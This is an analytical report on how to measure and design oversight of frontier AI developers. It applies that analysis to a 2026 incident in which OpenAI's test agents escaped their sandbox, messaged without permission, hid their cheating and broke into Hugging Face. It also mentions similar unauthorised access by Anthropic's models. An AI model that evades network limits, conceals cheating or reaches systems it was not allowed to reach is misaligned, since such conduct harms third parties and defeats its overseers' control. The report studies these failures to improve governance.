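Rosenbacke and colleagues set a minimum standard for anyone who claims to have frontier AI under control. Anyone making this claim must name the person who owns the decision, give the date when the arrangement took or takes effect, and provide a number that someone else can measure. They must also point to a stop that somebody has used, or tested in front of independent observers. If nobody has done either, they may say so.

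Suppose a journalist asks Corvane who can halt a dangerous training run. The answer "Our safety committee considers a range of views" would meet none of these requirements. A useful reply would be: "Ines Varga, our head of security, has had this power since 1 March. Colleagues have challenged 40 of her decisions, and she has changed six. She has not stopped anything yet, but in May outsiders watched a shutdown drill that took 19 minutes." Corvane could still be lying, but the journalist would have facts to check and a person to question.

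Naming a person can backfire, because people who fear blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. The paper mentions surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing very sick patients. Under its proposed test, a decision would therefore be judged by what the person knew and how she answered objections, even if the result was bad. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in this kind of record-keeping, but a journalist can apply their test without buying anything.

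### Effects and independence

The most direct measure of oversight is how many releases a developer delayed or changed after an overseer found a problem. A low number may mean that the developer fixes problems early or that it ignores the overseer, so it helps to count the findings too. If testers reported 40 serious faults in a year and Corvane changed its plans twice, someone should check what happened with the other 38 faults.

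A developer can inflate the number by announcing a launch date it never expected to meet and then postponing "for safety". Some delays also have nothing to do with an overseer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company delayed its most advanced training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, but no outside overseer had found the problem. Not every change is an improvement, either. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hugging Face said that safeguards in American models had kept it from using them to investigate the attack.

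The share of completed reviews that the public can read, along with how long each took to appear, is a better measure than the number of published findings, because an overseer can publish twenty harmless results and hold back the one that matters. A long list of problems may also reflect a careful search, since a developer that never looks has none to report. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic went through about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

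An overseer's financial independence should be measured by the share of its budget that the companies could withhold. This can differ greatly from the share they pay, because a fixed levy could supply all of a regulator's money without giving any company control over it. For METR at Anthropic the share would be zero, but this measure would not account for METR's free use of the company's models. It also would not account for a minister's power to cut a regulator's budget.

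Job moves are harder to interpret. If four of the ten people who leave an AI regulator in a year join developers, they may have been lenient in the hope of a job, or the regulator may have hired people whom developers want. If none of the ten joins a developer, they may be unusually loyal, or they may lack the skills a developer would pay for. Officials' decisions in their last year are more revealing, because they can show whether those who joined developers cleared their future employers' models more readily than their colleagues cleared similar ones.

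### Time to check, and whether anyone has used the stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two times for each new generation of models. The first is the build time, from the start of training until the model was ready for release. The second is how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose scope the team had fixed beforehand. An outsider who doesn't know when training began can use the number of days between releases in place of the build time.

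METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. If Corvane released a model every eight weeks, a single team that spent eleven weeks reviewing each one would fall behind.

52 weeks ÷ 8 = 6.5 releases a year

52 weeks ÷ 11 ≈ 4.7 reviews a year

A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end three weeks after the next model came out.

A review that takes longer than the gap between releases isn't necessarily a failure, and a fast one may be superficial. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a developer starts on the next model before anyone has properly assessed the problems in the last one. They want the overseer to record the times and keep the original logs, because they expect people to manipulate the timings as soon as the results matter. Corvane, for example, could say that training began a month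 later than it did.

The record of stops needs the most careful interpretation. Switzerland's financial regulator voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A regulator that has never stopped anything may be weak, or it may be so credible that companies give way earlier. Frequent stops are also ambiguous, because they may show that a developer's own controls are failing. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the most informative number to be how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop became necessary.

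What the stop covers also matters. The US government's interventions of June 2026 applied to products for customers, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. Those interventions would still have satisfied a check on whether the government had ever used a stop.

A drill can provide evidence when nobody has needed a real stop. But if Corvane warns its engineers and holds the drill on a Tuesday morning, observers learn little about whether it could stop the model on a holiday weekend. Observers should choose the time and check that every copy of the model has stopped.

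### The OpenAI incident, May to July 2026

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's training and hacking tests got around network restrictions, communicated without permission, tried to hide their cheating and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, with no human directing the individual steps.

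Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes what Hugging Face disclosed before anyone had publicly identified the attacker.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet against the rules | One internal team at OpenAI saw some of this |
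| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it | OpenAI's security responders |
| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July | The responders, and JFrog, the software's maker, which OpenAI told about a flaw on 6 July |
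| 8 to 13 July | Agents got back onto the internet and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an attack. OpenAI had not connected it to its own agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack. It told Hugging Face and stopped the test | OpenAI's leadership and Hugging Face |
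| 21 July | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible | Everyone |

By this account, OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first sighting to understand what had happened. Staff handling the July outage did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. After the rebuild, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The company has since acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

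Accounts differ on when OpenAI realised its agent was the source of the hack. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised this after Hugging Face's post on 16 July. OpenAI says it found the evidence on 20 July, and that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Someone with the power to read OpenAI's internal messages could settle the dispute.

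OpenAI's first statement also needed correcting. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, so a rule that applies only before a release would not have covered it.

### What government did

Around 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet, the Trump administration cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 Sol later turned out to be the second model in the attack, though the prototype carried out most of it.

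After the disclosure, the White House said it was monitoring the incident, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Altman was in Washington the following week to push for a quick release of OpenAI's latest model. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) added that OpenAI wanted the government's approval for that release. This gave officials some leverage over the release, but not over the tests that had gone wrong.

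California's SB 53 did not require a report of the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reported that an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law also requires summaries of internal-use risk, but these are normally due every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. That schedule is too slow for an incident that went from an outage to a break-in within a week.

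California's attorney general announced an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records, with little success. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien note in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that no federal rule required a report either. They want Congress to ask every developer how often its internal models overstepped their permissions in the past year, and how many of those cases it disclosed to anyone. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

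OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the period they could examine as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had responded. The public therefore knows a lot about the agents' behaviour but much less about why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

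The UN panel relied on the two companies' disclosures and METR's investigation, so it had the same gap in its evidence. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) criticizes the panel for treating a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the models. That is somewhat unfair, since *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) identifies overlooked basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the panel's report does call the agents' goals the graver concern, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a full account of the managers' decisions.

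### The same incident under five arrangements

Governments were already testing and buying OpenAI's models in July 2026. We can only infer what would have happened under an industry body, a licensed verifier or a regulator with resident examiners.

| Arrangement | Documented | Inferred: who would have learned, and when | Inferred: power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing partner | AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI never meant to release the main model | Government testers, when OpenAI chose to tell them, probably after 20 July | Could advise OpenAI and help with repairs |
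| Buyer | OpenAI said the incident did not affect its products or customer data | Purchasing officials, on 21 July with everyone else, unless a contract covered internal incidents | Could stop buying, but not halt the test |
| Industry body | None existed | Its staff, soon after 20 July, if members had to report incidents | Could warn other developers, and punish OpenAI if its rules covered internal tests |
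| Licensed verifier | None existed. METR and Redwood came in afterwards, on agreed terms | The verifier, at its next inspection, or earlier if OpenAI had to report the outage | Could withhold its certificate |
| Public regulator with resident examiners | None existed, and California's reporting rule did not apply | An examiner, possibly on 27 June and more probably on 5 July | Could forbid OpenAI to resume the tests, if the law covered internal use |

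A testing partner could have known the danger was real without knowing about the escape. OpenAI cited AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, complex hacking operations. But governments mostly test models that are headed for release. When the Commerce Department announced tests of Microsoft, Google and xAI models in May, it said the companies would hand over the models before public deployment, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

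OpenAI was in the buyer's position as a customer of Hugging Face, and it asked about its own data the day after Hugging Face announced the attack. A ministry that used ChatGPT would have had even less reason to ask about a research prototype it had not bought.

An industry body would have been most useful for warning others. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, and the UN panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. But the body's warnings would have depended on a prompt report, and OpenAI could not have reported its part in the Hugging Face attack until it knew about it. A duty to report the outage on 5 July would have helped more.

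A licensed verifier could have learned of the outage the same way. But if it inspected OpenAI only every few months, it would probably have arrived after the attack. It could then have refused to certify OpenAI's controls, which might have persuaded the company to improve them before the next test.

Of the five, only the regulator with resident examiners had a realistic chance of preventing the break-in. By 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began, there had been a sighting in May, an alert in June and a serious compromise of an internal service. OpenAI had already taken the service offline, so an examiner who knew about all three events could simply have told the company not to resume the tests until it explained how the agents had got so far.

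She might also have missed it. She would have seen the three events among many other alerts, not in a timeline where they look like a pattern, and OpenAI's own responders thought they had solved the problem. JPMorgan's resident examiners missed warning signs too. Stopping tests also has a downside, because developers use them to find out how dangerous a model is before customers get it. In this case the downside would have been small, perhaps a week's delay to one set of tests.

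### Checking OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI has since written a rule for the kind of decision its staff faced on 27 June. If an alert brings in its safety, security and research teams and they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this attack, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a different one.

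By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, the rule contains a number but leaves the decision to teams instead of a named person. It also might not have changed what happened in June, when staff quickly traced the activity to its source and judged it acceptable. An outsider could ask OpenAI how many alerts its teams have dismissed since August, who dismissed them, and how many led to a pause.
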